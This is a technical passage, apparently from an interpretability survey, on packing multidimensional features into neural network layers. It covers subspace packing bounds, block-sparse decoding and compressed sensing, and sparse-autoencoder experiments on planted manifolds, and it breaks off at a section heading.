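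Subspaces that meet these conditions are simple to build from directions, even though the conditions are so strict that, as Fickus and colleagues remark, one might doubt that any interesting examples exist. The construction starts with N directions wᵢ in a layer of width d/k and places k copies of that layer side by side to make a layer of width d. Feature i has its first coordinate along wᵢ in the first copy, its second along wᵢ in the second copy, and so on. The overlap matrix between features i and j is then wᵢ · wⱼ times the identity, so all the principal angles between them are equal. If the directions have the least possible overlap, the subspaces do too.

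For example, three directions 120° apart in a plane become three planes in four dimensions with δ = ½. The 2,048 planes of Calderbank and colleagues are built the same way from 2,048 directions at width 64. King (2019) proves in *Constructing Subspace Packings from Other Packings* that the network can also apply a separate rotation to each feature's coordinates before writing them into the copies, without changing the principal angles.

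The copying method works only when k divides d. In 2017, Fickus and colleagues did not know whether an equi-isoclinic tight fusion frame could exist when k does not divide d. Iverson and O list examples, including one with five planes in five dimensions and another with six three-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions, both with δ = ½.

There is also a limit on how many subspaces can be equi-isoclinic, meaning that all the principal angles between all pairs are equal. The projection matrices of such subspaces are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than the space of symmetric matrices has dimensions, which is d(d + 1)/2. Lemmens and Seidel lowered this limit by looking at the other projections from inside one of the subspaces. If P₁ is its projection matrix, then P₁PⱼP₁ is always the same multiple of P₁. This confines the projection matrices to a smaller space and gives

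N ≤ d(d + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2 + 1

Iverson and O impose the condition for three of the subspaces at once and obtain

N ≤ d(d + 1)/2 − 3k(k + 1)/2 + 3

At width 128, this lowers the limit from 8,254 to 8,250 for planes and from 6,177 to 2,019 for 64-dimensional subspaces, though the true maximum for the latter is 14. When d = 2k, the maximum is known exactly. It equals 2 plus the Radon–Hurwitz number of k, which depends on the largest power of 2 that divides k. For every odd k, the maximum is three subspaces.

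Iverson and O also prove another lower limit on the overlap, which is useful when each subspace takes up a large part of the layer. If N is greater than d/k, some pair has δ of at least 1/⌊d/k⌋. For example, the dimensions of three 50-dimensional subspaces add up to 150, which exceeds a layer width of 128, so one can choose a vector from each, not all zero, such that the three add up to zero. The other two vectors must then cancel the longest one, and each can cancel at most a fraction δ of its length. So 2δ ≥ 1, which means some pair has δ of at least 0.5. The Welch-type limit gives only 0.29.

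### Exponentially many subspaces

When networks can tolerate more overlap, the number of directions grows exponentially with the width. A layer can hold e^(Cdδ²) directions with pairwise inner products of at most δ, where C is a constant. Theorem 1 of Engels and colleagues extends this to subspaces. It guarantees at least

(1/k) e^(C₁dδ²/k²)

pairwise δ-orthogonal subspaces of dimension k, for some constant C₁.

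The proof takes a large set of directions whose pairwise inner products are at most some smaller number ε and sorts them into groups of k. Each group spans one subspace. A unit vector in that subspace is a weighted sum of the group's k directions. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(k/(1 − kε)). The inner product of two unit vectors from different groups is a sum of k² terms, each at most ε times the product of two weights. The total is therefore at most

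kε / (1 − kε)

Limiting the overlap between directions to ε = δ/(k(1 + δ)) keeps the overlap between the k-dimensional subspaces they span at or below δ. Substituting this ε into the count for directions puts k² in the denominator of the exponent.

This step assumes that all k² terms are as large as possible and have matching signs. In a typical overlap matrix, the entries have mixed signs and partly cancel. The copying construction does better because it turns directions at width d/k into subspaces at width d without increasing the overlap. It gives about e^(Cdδ²/k) subspaces, with k instead of k² in the denominator of the exponent.

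Random subspaces do better still. The following estimate is a derivation, not a theorem from the packing literature, though it uses only standard steps.

If p is the probability that a random subspace overlaps a given one by more than δ, then at least 1/p subspaces fit with no two overlapping by more than δ. To see this, suppose we choose the subspaces one at a time. After N choices, the subspaces already chosen rule out at most a fraction Np of all candidates, so there is room for another as long as Np is less than 1. *Volume of Metric Balls in High-Dimensional Complex Grassmann Manifolds* (2015) states this result, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, for complex subspaces, and the same reasoning works for real ones.

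To bound p, cover the unit vectors in each of the two subspaces with a finite grid, so that every unit vector is within 1/20 of a grid vector. A grid of 41ᵏ vectors is enough. If the two subspaces overlap by more than δ, some pair of grid vectors has an inner product larger than 0.9δ in absolute value. For any one pair, the probability of this is at most 2e^(−0.405dδ²), because one of the vectors points in a random direction relative to the other. There are 41²ᵏ pairs, so

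p ≤ 2 · 41²ᵏ · e^(−0.405dδ²)

and the number of subspaces that fit is at least

½ e^(0.405dδ² − 7.43k)

The feature dimension now subtracts a fixed amount from the exponent instead of dividing it. The exponent is positive once δ exceeds about 4.3√(k/d), and the subtraction removes less than half of the first term once δ exceeds about 6.1√(k/d).

The table compares the guarantees for a layer of width 4,096 at δ = 0.3. All three use the same count for directions, ½e^(dδ²/2), which guarantees about 6 × 10⁷⁹ directions in this layer.

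| k | Perpendicular subspaces | Guaranteed by grouping directions | Guaranteed by copying a narrower layer | Guaranteed by random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10³⁹ | 10⁵⁸ |
| 4 | 1,024 | 114 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| 8 | 512 | less than 1 | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10³⁸ |

For k = 4 and k = 8, grouping guarantees fewer subspaces than would fit without any overlap.

The constant 4.3 comes from the crude grid and could be smaller. Calderbank and colleagues study random subspaces whose dimension grows in proportion to the width and whose number grows like a power of the width. They prove that the largest overlap between any two stays below about 2.3√(k/d). No arrangement of that many subspaces can keep the largest overlap much below √(k/d), so random subspaces come within a small factor of the best possible. Simulations at width 1,000 agreed well with the theorem.

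Calderbank and colleagues also quote an exact formula for how the squared singular values λ₁, …, λₖ of a random overlap matrix are distributed. For large d, the factor that matters is

[(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₖ)]^((d − 2k − 1)/2)

When a pair of subspaces exceeds δ, the most likely reason is that one singular value is large while the others are small. For fixed k and growing d, the probability p of exceeding δ therefore shrinks like (1 − δ²)^(d/2), up to subexponential factors. The same expression holds for two random directions, so the guaranteed number of subspaces grows at the same exponential rate for every fixed k.

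At a given width, the slower-growing factors still affect the count. For a layer of width d = 4,096 and δ = 0.1, integrating the exact formula shows that at least about seven billion directions or a hundred million planes fit. At most 176 subspaces of dimension 64 fit, because √(64/4096) = 0.125 is above δ. The change from a very large guaranteed count to a small limit occurs around subspace dimension k = dδ², which is about 41 here.

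### Upper limits, and whether networks should prefer low dimensions

A simple argument limits the number of subspaces from above. Take any one unit vector from each. If the subspaces are pairwise δ-orthogonal, so are the vectors, which means that a layer can never hold more subspaces than directions at the same δ. *Bounds for codes in products of spaces, Grassmann and Stiefel manifolds* uses the same step to transfer limits on points on a sphere to sets of lines. A result by the mathematician Noga Alon then gives

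N ≤ e^(Cdδ² log(1/δ))

for δ between about 1/√d and ½. Together with the random construction, this puts the exponent between a multiple of dδ² and a multiple of dδ² log(1/δ) once δ is a few times √(k/d). Neither limit divides the exponent by k. The logarithmic gap between the two is the same one that exists for single directions.

Engels and colleagues give an upper limit, but the exponent in their theorem differs from the one in the last line of its proof. The theorem has C₂(d − kδ log(1/δ)), while the proof ends with C(d − k)δ² log(1/δ). For planes at width 4,096 and δ = 0.1, the exponent is about 4,096C₂ in the theorem and about 94C in the proof.

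The proof also has a gap. It fills each subspace with nearly perpendicular vectors and compares their total number with Alon's upper bound for the whole layer. But it also uses Alon's bound as the number of vectors in each subspace, and an upper bound does not guarantee that so many vectors exist.

The last line of the proof still holds with a larger constant. If k is at most d/2, then d is at most 2(d − k), so doubling the constant in the one-vector limit gives Engels and colleagues' formula. If k is greater than d/2, any two subspaces share a line, so no two are δ-orthogonal for δ below 1.

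Most published bounds on subspace packings limit the number of subspaces at a given chordal distance, which corresponds to average overlap, rather than the number that can be δ-orthogonal. Barg and Nogin's *A bound on Grassmannian codes* and later work on the same problem give bounds of this kind. Subspaces that are δ-orthogonal have an average overlap of at most δ², so these upper bounds apply to them too, but they become less useful as k grows. A random pair reaches an average overlap of a only if all k principal angles are unusually small together, which has a probability of roughly (1 − a)^(kd/2). The number of subspaces that fit under a limit on average overlap can therefore grow faster for larger k, and any valid upper bound has to allow for this.

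These results bear on a suggestion by Engels and colleagues, whose two limits are far apart. They reason that if the lower limit is close to the truth, networks are under strong pressure to store each feature in as few dimensions as possible. Using planes instead of directions would divide the exponent by four. They suggest this pressure might explain the compressed representations that other researchers had found in toy problems.

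The lower limit is far below the true capacity, so this incentive largely disappears. When δ is well above √(k/d), a plane uses far less of a layer's capacity than the theorem suggests, and even the numbers the theorem guarantees are much larger than any plausible number of features. A weaker incentive remains because √(k/d) rises with k, and only a limited number of features fit once their dimension exceeds dδ². The number of features that can be active at once may be a tighter constraint than the number a layer can store. Engels and colleagues caution that their bound assumes every feature has the maximum dimension, whereas a real network may have mostly one-dimensional features and only a few larger ones.

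### Sharing the width among subspaces

The fractional dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how much of a layer one direction takes up, has a natural extension to a subspace of dimension k:

Dᵢ = k² / Σⱼ tr(PᵢPⱼ)

The sum includes the term for subspace i itself, which is k. A subspace perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = k, and any overlap makes Dᵢ smaller. Dividing Dᵢ by k gives the share per dimension.

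The values still add up to at most d. This too is a derivation, and it follows the argument that Fred Zhang gave for directions. The sum in the denominator is tr(PᵢS), where S is the sum of all the projection matrices as before. Let S⁺ be the matrix that inverts S within the span of the stored subspaces and sends everything perpendicular to them to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

k² = (tr Pᵢ)² ≤ tr(PᵢS) · tr(PᵢS⁺)

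Dividing both sides by tr(PᵢS) gives Dᵢ ≤ tr(PᵢS⁺). Summing over all subspaces gives tr(SS⁺) on the right, which is the rank of S and so at most d. The quantity tr(PᵢS⁺) is the subspace version of the leverage score.

The sum equals the rank of S exactly when S stretches all the vectors in any one stored subspace by the same factor. This happens when the projection matrices add up to a multiple of the identity, and then Dᵢ = d/N for every subspace. For example, the three planes in four dimensions with δ = ½ each have Dᵢ = 4/3. It also happens when the layer splits into perpendicular regions and the projection matrices within each region add up to a multiple of that region's identity. The directions in the 2022 toy model grouped into small regular shapes in a similar way.

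The same proof works when the features have different dimensions, with kᵢ in place of k. *Tight p-fusion frames* (Bachoc and Ehler, 2012) proves a related result for such mixtures. Let m be the sum of the feature dimensions. The sum of tr(PᵢPⱼ) over all i and j, including i = j, is at least m²/d, with equality exactly when the projection matrices add up to a multiple of the identity. In that case, each feature's share of the layer is Dᵢ = kᵢd/m, which is proportional to its dimension. If 100 directions and 50 planes had such an arrangement at width 128, each direction would have Dᵢ = 0.64 and each plane 1.28, and together they would use all 128 dimensions.

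Trained networks need not give all the coordinates of a feature equal length or make them perpendicular. If Wᵢ is the matrix whose columns are the vectors along which the network writes the coordinates, one can replace Pᵢ with Aᵢ = WᵢWᵢᵀ:

Dᵢ = (tr Aᵢ)² / Σⱼ tr(AᵢAⱼ)

For k = 1, the definition of Dᵢ reduces to the 2022 formula. The sum of Dᵢ over all features is still at most d. A circle that a network flattens into an ellipse has a smaller Dᵢ, even if it overlaps with no other feature. If one axis is half as long as the other, Dᵢ is 1.47 instead of 2.

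Fractional dimensionality depends on average overlap, so it can miss differences that matter for interference. For example, every plane in the shared-line and tilted pairs from the previous section has Dᵢ = 4/(2 + 1) = 4/3, but a readout can fully separate only the tilted planes.

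## Reading multidimensional features back from a sparse sum

Packing many subspaces into a layer is useful only if a decoder can recover from the activation vector h which features are active and where each one lies in its subspace. The linear readout zᵢ = Vᵢᵀh picks up interference, so the decoder needs a nonlinear step that removes the false readings of inactive features and keeps the readings of active ones usable. In the 2022 toy model, that step is a ReLU on each coordinate.

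### A ReLU on each coordinate

For example, copying three directions 120° apart gives three planes in four dimensions with δ = ½. Any two of the directions have inner product −½, so the overlap matrix between any two of the planes is −½ times the identity. If only feature 1 is active, with value (0.6, −0.8), its reading is correct, and the readings for features 2 and 3 are both (−0.3, 0.4).

For the original three directions, the ReLU would remove both false readings of a positive value, since they are negative. For the planes, it turns the three readings into (0.6, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.4), which erases the larger coordinate of the true value and keeps part of each false reading.

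One fault of the ReLU is that it leaves unchanged only points whose coordinates are all positive or zero. These points form a cone that fills a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of a k-dimensional space, such as a quarter of a plane. If all directions of the value are equally likely, the ReLU discards half of the value's squared length on average. For this reason, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) leaves the ReLU out of its decoders for multidimensional features.

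The other fault is that the result depends on the axes, and no choice of axes suits every value. If the first axis of each plane pointed along the value of feature 1, that feature would read (1, 0) and the other two (−0.5, 0), so the ReLU would keep the true reading and remove both false ones. If the axis pointed the opposite way, the ReLU would remove the true reading and keep both false ones.

A two-sided threshold, which moves each coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount, solves the cone problem, but its effect still depends on the choice of axes. With a threshold of 0.3, a point at 30° on the unit circle moves from (0.87, 0.50) to (0.57, 0.20), which lies at 19°. A false reading of length 0.4 disappears if it lies halfway between the axes, but only shrinks to 0.1 if it lies along one of them.

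### A threshold on the length of the block

The natural alternative is to treat the k coordinates of a feature as one block and apply the threshold to the block's length. Fel and colleagues use the block soft-threshold, a standard operation in statistics:

shrink(zᵢ) = max(1 − θ/‖zᵢ‖, 0) zᵢ

A reading of length θ or less becomes zero, and a longer one is shortened by θ but keeps its direction. Rotating the axes does not change any length, so the result is the same for every choice of axes.

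In the three-plane example, the false readings of features 2 and 3 have length exactly 0.5, so setting θ = 0.5 removes them. Feature 1 becomes (0.3, −0.4), which has the right direction but half the right length. Doubling it restores the value, but this is exact only for values of length 1. A value of length 0.75 would come out with length 0.5. The negative bias in the pentagon caused the same problem. A decoder can avoid the shrinkage by leaving the longest readings unchanged and setting the rest to zero.

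The block soft-threshold of z is the vector u that minimizes ½‖u − z‖² + θ‖u‖. Among vectors of a given length, the one closest to z points in the same direction as z, so only the length is left to choose. The best length is ‖z‖ − θ, or zero if that is negative. Statisticians call the penalty on block lengths the group lasso.

A sum of ReLU units can approximate the length of a block, which no single unit in an ordinary network layer computes. If eight units read a plane along evenly spaced directions, the sum of their outputs is proportional to the length of the reading to within about 8%, whatever its angle. A network can therefore apply a threshold to length by using extra units.

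How much overlap can such a threshold tolerate? Suppose s features are active, all with length 1, and no two subspaces overlap by more than δ. The reading of an inactive feature has a length of at most sδ, and the reading of an active one has a length of at least 1 − (s − 1)δ. Some threshold separates the two whenever

s < ½ (1 + 1/δ)

This is Eldar and colleagues' condition for features with perpendicular axes. It allows only one active feature in the three-plane example. No decoder could recover two, because any two of the planes together span all four dimensions, so every activation vector is a sum of two points, one from each plane, whichever pair is chosen.

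The single threshold works reliably only when the active features have similar lengths. With δ = 0.1 and five active features, four of length 1 and one of length 0.2, an inactive feature can have a reading of length 0.42, enough to hide the weak feature. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, one of the two methods covered by the theorem of Eldar and colleagues, handles this by finding strong features first. It selects the feature with the longest reading, fits the values of all features selected so far to h by least squares, subtracts the fit, and repeats on the remainder. When the condition holds, it selects an active feature at every step and finishes in at most s steps.

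The least-squares fit also removes interference between simultaneously active features, which no threshold can do. Once the decoder knows which subspaces are active, it can find the features' values by solving a set of linear equations, provided those subspaces are linearly independent.

Fel and colleagues derive the use of blocks from a probabilistic model. Each feature is active with probability q, its value is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R, and the activation vector includes Gaussian noise of variance σ² per coordinate. The most probable set of values minimizes

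½ ‖h − Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² log(((1 − q)/q) · vol), where vol is the volume of the ball. The penalty counts blocks, so the coordinates inside an active block cost nothing extra, and rarer features need stronger evidence. Fel and colleagues add that λ grows with the dimension of the block, so that a feature gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. As written, this depends on the units of measurement, because the formula compares a probability with a density. Averaging over the values inside a block, rather than taking the best one, replaces vol by vol/(2πσ²)^(k/2). This version has no units, and it grows with k as long as R is well above σ√k.

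### How wide the layer must be

Finding the exact minimum of that expression is NP-hard in general. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides faster methods and results on how many measurements they need. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) shows how to apply it to a sum of points from s subspaces chosen out of N known ones. Placing the N bases side by side gives a matrix with d rows and Nk columns. The unknown is a list of Nk coordinates in which at most s blocks are nonzero, and the d entries of the activation vector are the measurements.

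Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, prove that a decoder that uses the blocks can recover such signals from a number of random measurements, here the width, of order

sk + s log(N/s)

A decoder that ignores the grouping needs a width of order sk log(N/s). Baraniuk and colleagues improve on this by changing one step in existing algorithms. Their versions repeatedly keep the blocks with the largest norm instead of the largest individual coordinates.

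For example, suppose 10 of 10,000 four-dimensional features are active. Using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factors, the grouped formula gives 40 + 69 = 109 and the ungrouped one gives 276.

The two terms correspond to the values and the identities of the active features, both of which a decoder has to find. The values take sk numbers with or without grouping. Identifying the active features means choosing among about 3 × 10³³ sets of 10 blocks with grouping, or about 10¹³⁶ sets of 40 separate coordinates without it. The natural logarithms of these counts are 77 and 314, and s log(N/s) roughly approximates the first. Grouping makes almost no difference when k = 1, but for large k it reduces the required width by a factor approaching log(N/s).

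The theorem relies on a property called the restricted isometry property. In its block version, which Eldar and Mishali introduced, the layer must nearly preserve the length of every block-sparse signal:

(1 − ε)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖f‖²

Here f lists the values of all the features, and the condition must hold whenever at most 2s of them are nonzero. The limit is 2s because two inputs with at most s active features each can differ in up to 2s features. If ε is below 1, two such inputs can never produce the same activation vector unless they are identical. The ordinary property is harder to satisfy because it must also hold when the same number of nonzero coordinates is scattered over many blocks. Eldar and Mishali prove that random matrices have the block property with overwhelming probability, and that they are substantially more likely to have it than the ordinary property.

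*Compressive Sensing of Analog Signals Using Discrete Prolate Spheroidal Sequences* (2011) gives a sufficient width with some of the constants filled in:

d ≥ [2s (k log(42/ε) + log(eN/s)) + log(4/β)] / c

The probability that the property fails is at most β, and c depends on ε and the type of random matrix. The log(42/ε) term comes from covering all possible values with a fine grid, as in the earlier estimate of how many random subspaces fit. For the example with ε = ½, the numerator is already above 500, so the figures 109 and 276 are useful for comparing the two decoders, but neither is a safe width for an actual layer.

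A rough calculation for the simple length threshold gives the same scaling with explicit constants. Suppose the subspaces have random orientations and the s active features all have length 1. Each coordinate of a false reading then has a typical size of √(s/d), and the longest false reading among N inactive features has a length of about √(s/d) · (√k + √(2 log N)). Keeping it below ½ requires

d ≥ 4s (√k + √(2 log N))²

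which is about 1,600 in the example. A filter that examines each coordinate separately has a harder task. A value of length 1 may be spread evenly over its k coordinates, so that each is only 1/√k, and the threshold has to lie at about half of that. This requires d ≥ 8sk log(Nk), or about 3,400. Both figures apply to a typical input. They do not guarantee that every possible input is recoverable.

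A guarantee that holds for every input but is based only on the pairwise overlap δ, called worst-case block coherence in signal processing, needs far more width when the number of active features s is large. With 10 active features, the condition s < ½(1 + 1/δ) requires δ to be below 1/19. By the lower limit on overlap from the previous section, the width must then be at least about 1,390. When N is very large, the required width grows as 4s²k, quadratically in s. Guarantees based on the restricted isometry property have a linear dependence on s because the property describes groups of subspaces jointly, and overlaps within a large group partly cancel. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap between one fixed linear readout and sparse optimisation for features that are single directions.

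Nobody can efficiently check whether a given matrix has the restricted isometry property. Baraniuk and colleagues note that checking the ordinary version is NP-complete. Researchers who know a trained network's features can compute δ by going through each pair, but the stronger guarantees apply only if the network's subspaces behave like random ones.

Calderbank and colleagues discuss a middle way for matrices that are not random. One-step group thresholding, which reads every block once and keeps the longest readings, has a guarantee of nearly the best possible order if two quantities are small. One is δ. The other is the average block coherence, the largest value over all features i of

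‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ VᵢᵀVⱼ‖ / (N − 1)

where the double bars denote the largest singular value. This quantity is different from the average overlap, because it adds the overlap matrices before measuring their size, so that positive and negative entries can cancel. It therefore depends on the axes. Calderbank and colleagues give an algorithm that flips the signs of some blocks and so reduces the average block coherence, without moving any subspace or changing δ.

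In all of these results, the decoder already knows the N subspaces. That may be reasonable for the later layers of a network, whose weights have adapted to the features during training, but interpretability researchers have to learn the subspaces from the activations. With noise, the error of the practical methods is at most a constant times the size of the noise. Without noise, the example would need a width of only 2sk = 80, but the decoder would have to search through every combination of features, and even a tiny amount of noise could make its answer badly wrong.

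Neuroscientists use the word capacity for a different limit. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, treat all the responses to one category, such as every view of a dog, as a manifold, meaning a curved surface or other continuous set of points. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe manifold capacity as the critical number of manifolds per neuron that a linear classifier can separate. It depends on the manifolds' dimension and radius, because every point of a manifold must lie on the correct side of the dividing plane. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) expresses this condition as a margin that even the worst point must meet. For single points with random labels, the classical limit is two per neuron, so the total grows in proportion to the width, whereas the number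 of δ-orthogonal subspaces can grow exponentially. These results are compatible because the classifier handles one manifold at a time and returns a label, while the decoder of a sparse sum must recover the values of several features at once.

### Block decoders on planted features

Two experiments from 2026 test decoders that have to learn the subspaces. Both use planted features in randomly chosen subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, so the results concern decoding and cannot show whether a network would arrive at such a packing during training. Both also activate four features at a time, for which the formula sk + s log(N/s) gives only about 20 dimensions, well below the 128 available.

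Fel and colleagues plant 128 features, which they call factors. Half are line segments, which need one dimension each. The other half are curved manifolds of seven kinds: circles and disks, which need two dimensions, and spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, which need three. The dimensions add up to about 237, nearly twice the layer's width. Fel and colleagues rescale the factors to the same typical length, then place each one in the layer with a random orthonormal map. Each activation vector is the sum of points from four randomly chosen factors, without noise. They train the decoders on 300,000 such vectors and test them on another 100,000.

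The baseline is a sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool that learns many directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of directions it may use on each input. The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues learn blocks of directions instead, and come in three forms. The vanilla form computes the readings with a freely learned linear map and keeps a fixed number of blocks, those with the longest readings. The Grassmannian form requires perpendicular directions within each block and reads and writes with the same directions, apart from one overall scale. The group lasso form also uses a freely learned linear map, but selects blocks with the soft-threshold.

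Fel and colleagues score a decoder by matching each factor to the block whose activity best predicts when the factor is present, and calculating R², the share of the variance in the factor's contribution that this block alone reconstructs. For the TopK autoencoder, they match each factor to as many directions as it has dimensions. The upper reference point is an oracle that is given the active subspaces and fits their values by least squares.

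| Decoder | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, modified | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, as published | 0.38 |

The block-sparse featurizers score close to what the interference estimate predicts. If a decoder knew a factor's subspace and read it linearly, the three other active factors would add an error of 3k/128 on average. Averaged over the 128 factors, this gives an R² of 0.96. The featurizers therefore seem to have found the right subspaces almost perfectly, and uncorrected interference from the other active factors is enough to explain most of the remaining error. In exact arithmetic, the oracle would score 1, because the active subspaces have at most 12 dimensions in total and are almost certainly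 independent. The 0.01 missing from its score presumably comes from numerical details.

The guarantee based on pairwise overlap does not cover this success. For four active features, it requires δ below 1/7, or 0.143, but two random three-dimensional subspaces at this width typically have singular values of about √(3/128), or 0.153, and the worst pairs overlap more.

The TopK autoencoder in this comparison is the vanilla featurizer with blocks of size one. It can use negative coefficients, so its low score comes from the missing groups, not from a ReLU. Fel and colleagues explain that limiting the number of active directions encourages an autoencoder to break a manifold into pieces. Reconstructing a point on a circle exactly takes two active directions, but one direction from a large enough set comes close. With seven directions evenly spaced around the circle and only the nearest one active,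 the autoencoder explains 93.5% of the variance.

The scoring method penalizes this solution heavily. Any two of the seven directions cover two sevenths of the circle, so together they would get an R² of about 0.27, even though all seven together preserve most of the information. A low score can therefore mean that the autoencoder has spread a feature over many directions without losing it. The average of 0.53 also includes the 64 line segments, for which single directions are the right unit, so the curved manifolds may well have scored lower.

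The other two methods in the table also use multidimensional units, but they differ from the block-sparse model in other ways. SMixAE applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and had the method select the longest blocks separately for each input. R² rose from 0.71 to 0.85, though the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

A mixture of factor analyzers assumes that every activation vector comes from a single subspace. When several subspaces could explain a vector, it averages their reconstructions using weights that add up to one. This average cannot reproduce a sum of four factors. Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's learned subspaces, selected the best-fitting ones for each input, and fitted their values jointly by least squares, with an optional short round of further training. This raised R² from 0.38 to 0.88.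 The learned subspaces were mostly good, and the main problem was how the mixture combined them.

### What an ordinary sparse autoencoder does with a manifold

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how autoencoders with single directions treat planted manifolds. The experiment uses 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes. The shapes are the same as in the other experiment, except that the torus now takes four dimensions. The manifolds' dimensions add up to 126, so they could all have had perpendicular subspaces in the layer's 128 dimensions. They overlap only because the experimenters placed them at random, and the setup falls just short of superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it.

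Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK autoencoders on two million activation vectors. Each autoencoder had 512 directions and a limit on how many it could use per input, and these limits ranged from 3 to 25. They say an autoencoder captures a k-dimensional manifold if a fixed group of at most k directions reconstructs every point on it.

They also prove that a dictionary captures a manifold if it contains k directions that span the manifold's subspace, no two directions in the dictionary have an inner product of 1/(2k − 1) or more in absolute value, and the reconstruction error is small. This limit is one third for a plane and one fifth for a three-dimensional subspace. The theorem applies to an idealized decoder that uses matching pursuit on one manifold at a time, whereas the trained autoencoders compute all their coefficients in a single pass from a sum of four manifolds.

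As the limit on active directions rises, the autoencoders go through three regimes:

- **Shattering:** at low limits, different directions respond to different parts of a manifold and seldom fire together.
- **Capture:** at intermediate limits, a small group of directions spans the manifold's subspace.
- **Dilution:** at high limits, many redundant directions fire for each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

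To locate the capture regime, Bhalla and colleagues chose the k directions that best matched each manifold's subspace and calculated how much of the manifold these directions reconstructed. The score was highest at a limit of about four active directions. Most of the manifolds can't be captured in the full sense of the definition at that limit, because four active manifolds have 10.5 dimensions between them on average and the limit leaves one direction for each.

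The signs of the coefficients further limit how much of a feature the autoencoder can capture. A TopK autoencoder of this kind keeps its largest activations, which in practice are positive. With positive coefficients, two perpendicular directions can reconstruct only half the variance of a circle centred on zero, for the same reason that a ReLU discards half the squared length, and even the best pair of directions reconstructs less than three quarters. The peak at four therefore marks the most compact representation among the nine autoencoders, but that representation may still be far from complete.

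The middle regime appears at higher limits under a different measure. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each direction was active and fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that assigns a coupling to every pair of directions. A positive coupling means two directions fire together more often than the rest of the activity explains, and a negative one means they do so less often. With limits of roughly 8 to 16 active directions, the couplings formed clean groups that matched the planted manifolds. This range includes the 10.5 directions that full capture would need on average if coefficients could have either sign.

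Couplings can also reveal a manifold that the autoencoder has not captured. Capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions with strong couplings of either sign and recovered the shapes of all eight types of manifold, even outside the capture regime. For example, if an autoencoder has divided each of two circles among seven directions, two directions from the same circle would never fire together, while one direction from each circle would fire together by chance about 110 times in a million inputs.

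## What trained toy models do with grouped and correlated features

In the earlier sections, mathematicians or experimenters chose how to arrange the subspaces. In a trained network, the arrangement results from gradient descent and depends on which features are active together, which the packing bounds don't take into account. Most experiments on this question give each feature a single direction, but in some of them the features come in groups that behave partly like one multidimensional feature.

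### Why independent features split into perpendicular groups

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues tends to arrange independent, equally important features into small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, an arrangement called a tegum product. For example, five feature directions in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair along the line perpendicular to it.

The split looks wasteful, because spreading the directions through the whole layer would make the largest overlaps smaller. Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, explains when it pays. Suppose N features form g equal groups, each with d/g dimensions to itself, and two features in the same group typically overlap by ε. If a pair with overlap ε adds ε^α to the loss, the total is about

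N²ε^α / (2g)

Splitting the features into more groups leaves fewer pairs that interfere, but it raises ε, because low-dimensional spaces have less room for nearly perpendicular directions. Which effect is larger depends on the exponent α. Jermyn minimized the loss numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For α up to 2, several groups were best, and the best number fell as α rose. For α slightly above 2, a single group was best.

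The lower limit on overlap from the packing results may explain why the change comes near α = 2. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared inner products, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least N²/d − N. If the vectors and dimensions are split evenly into g perpendicular groups, each group contributes at least N²/(gd) − N/g, so the minimum total is still N²/d − N. With a squared loss, the best split and spread-out arrangements therefore have the same loss. Higher powers penalize a few large overlaps more than many small ones, which favours spreading out, while lower powers favour splitting.

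Results from a model with exactly this squared loss fit the argument. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of N features with only d squaring units. The features' overlaps enter the expected loss only through their squares, so splitting has no advantage, and the solutions always form one large block.

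In the ReLU model, sparsity changes the effective exponent α. When features are very sparse, most errors come from inputs with one active feature. A negative bias removes small false readings on those inputs, so only large overlaps increase the loss, which corresponds to a high α. On denser inputs, many overlaps add up and their average matters more. By Jermyn's argument, groups should therefore get larger as features become sparser, as Elhage and colleagues observed.

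In a comment on Jermyn's post, Neel Nanda objected that pairs of directions can be perpendicular without belonging to perpendicular groups. For example, eight directions in four dimensions could form two orthonormal bases tilted against each other, which would make 12 of the 28 pairs perpendicular, compared with 24 if the directions were arranged as four antipodal pairs. Jermyn replied with a similar count, but conceded that another arrangement might do even better.

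At most d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another. Given that limit, Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that the number of perpendicular pairs is greatest when the vectors are divided into d groups of equal size and every pair from different groups is perpendicular. Each group then lies on a line. A line has only two distinguishable directions, so with more than 2d features some groups need more than one dimension.

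### What full capacity implies

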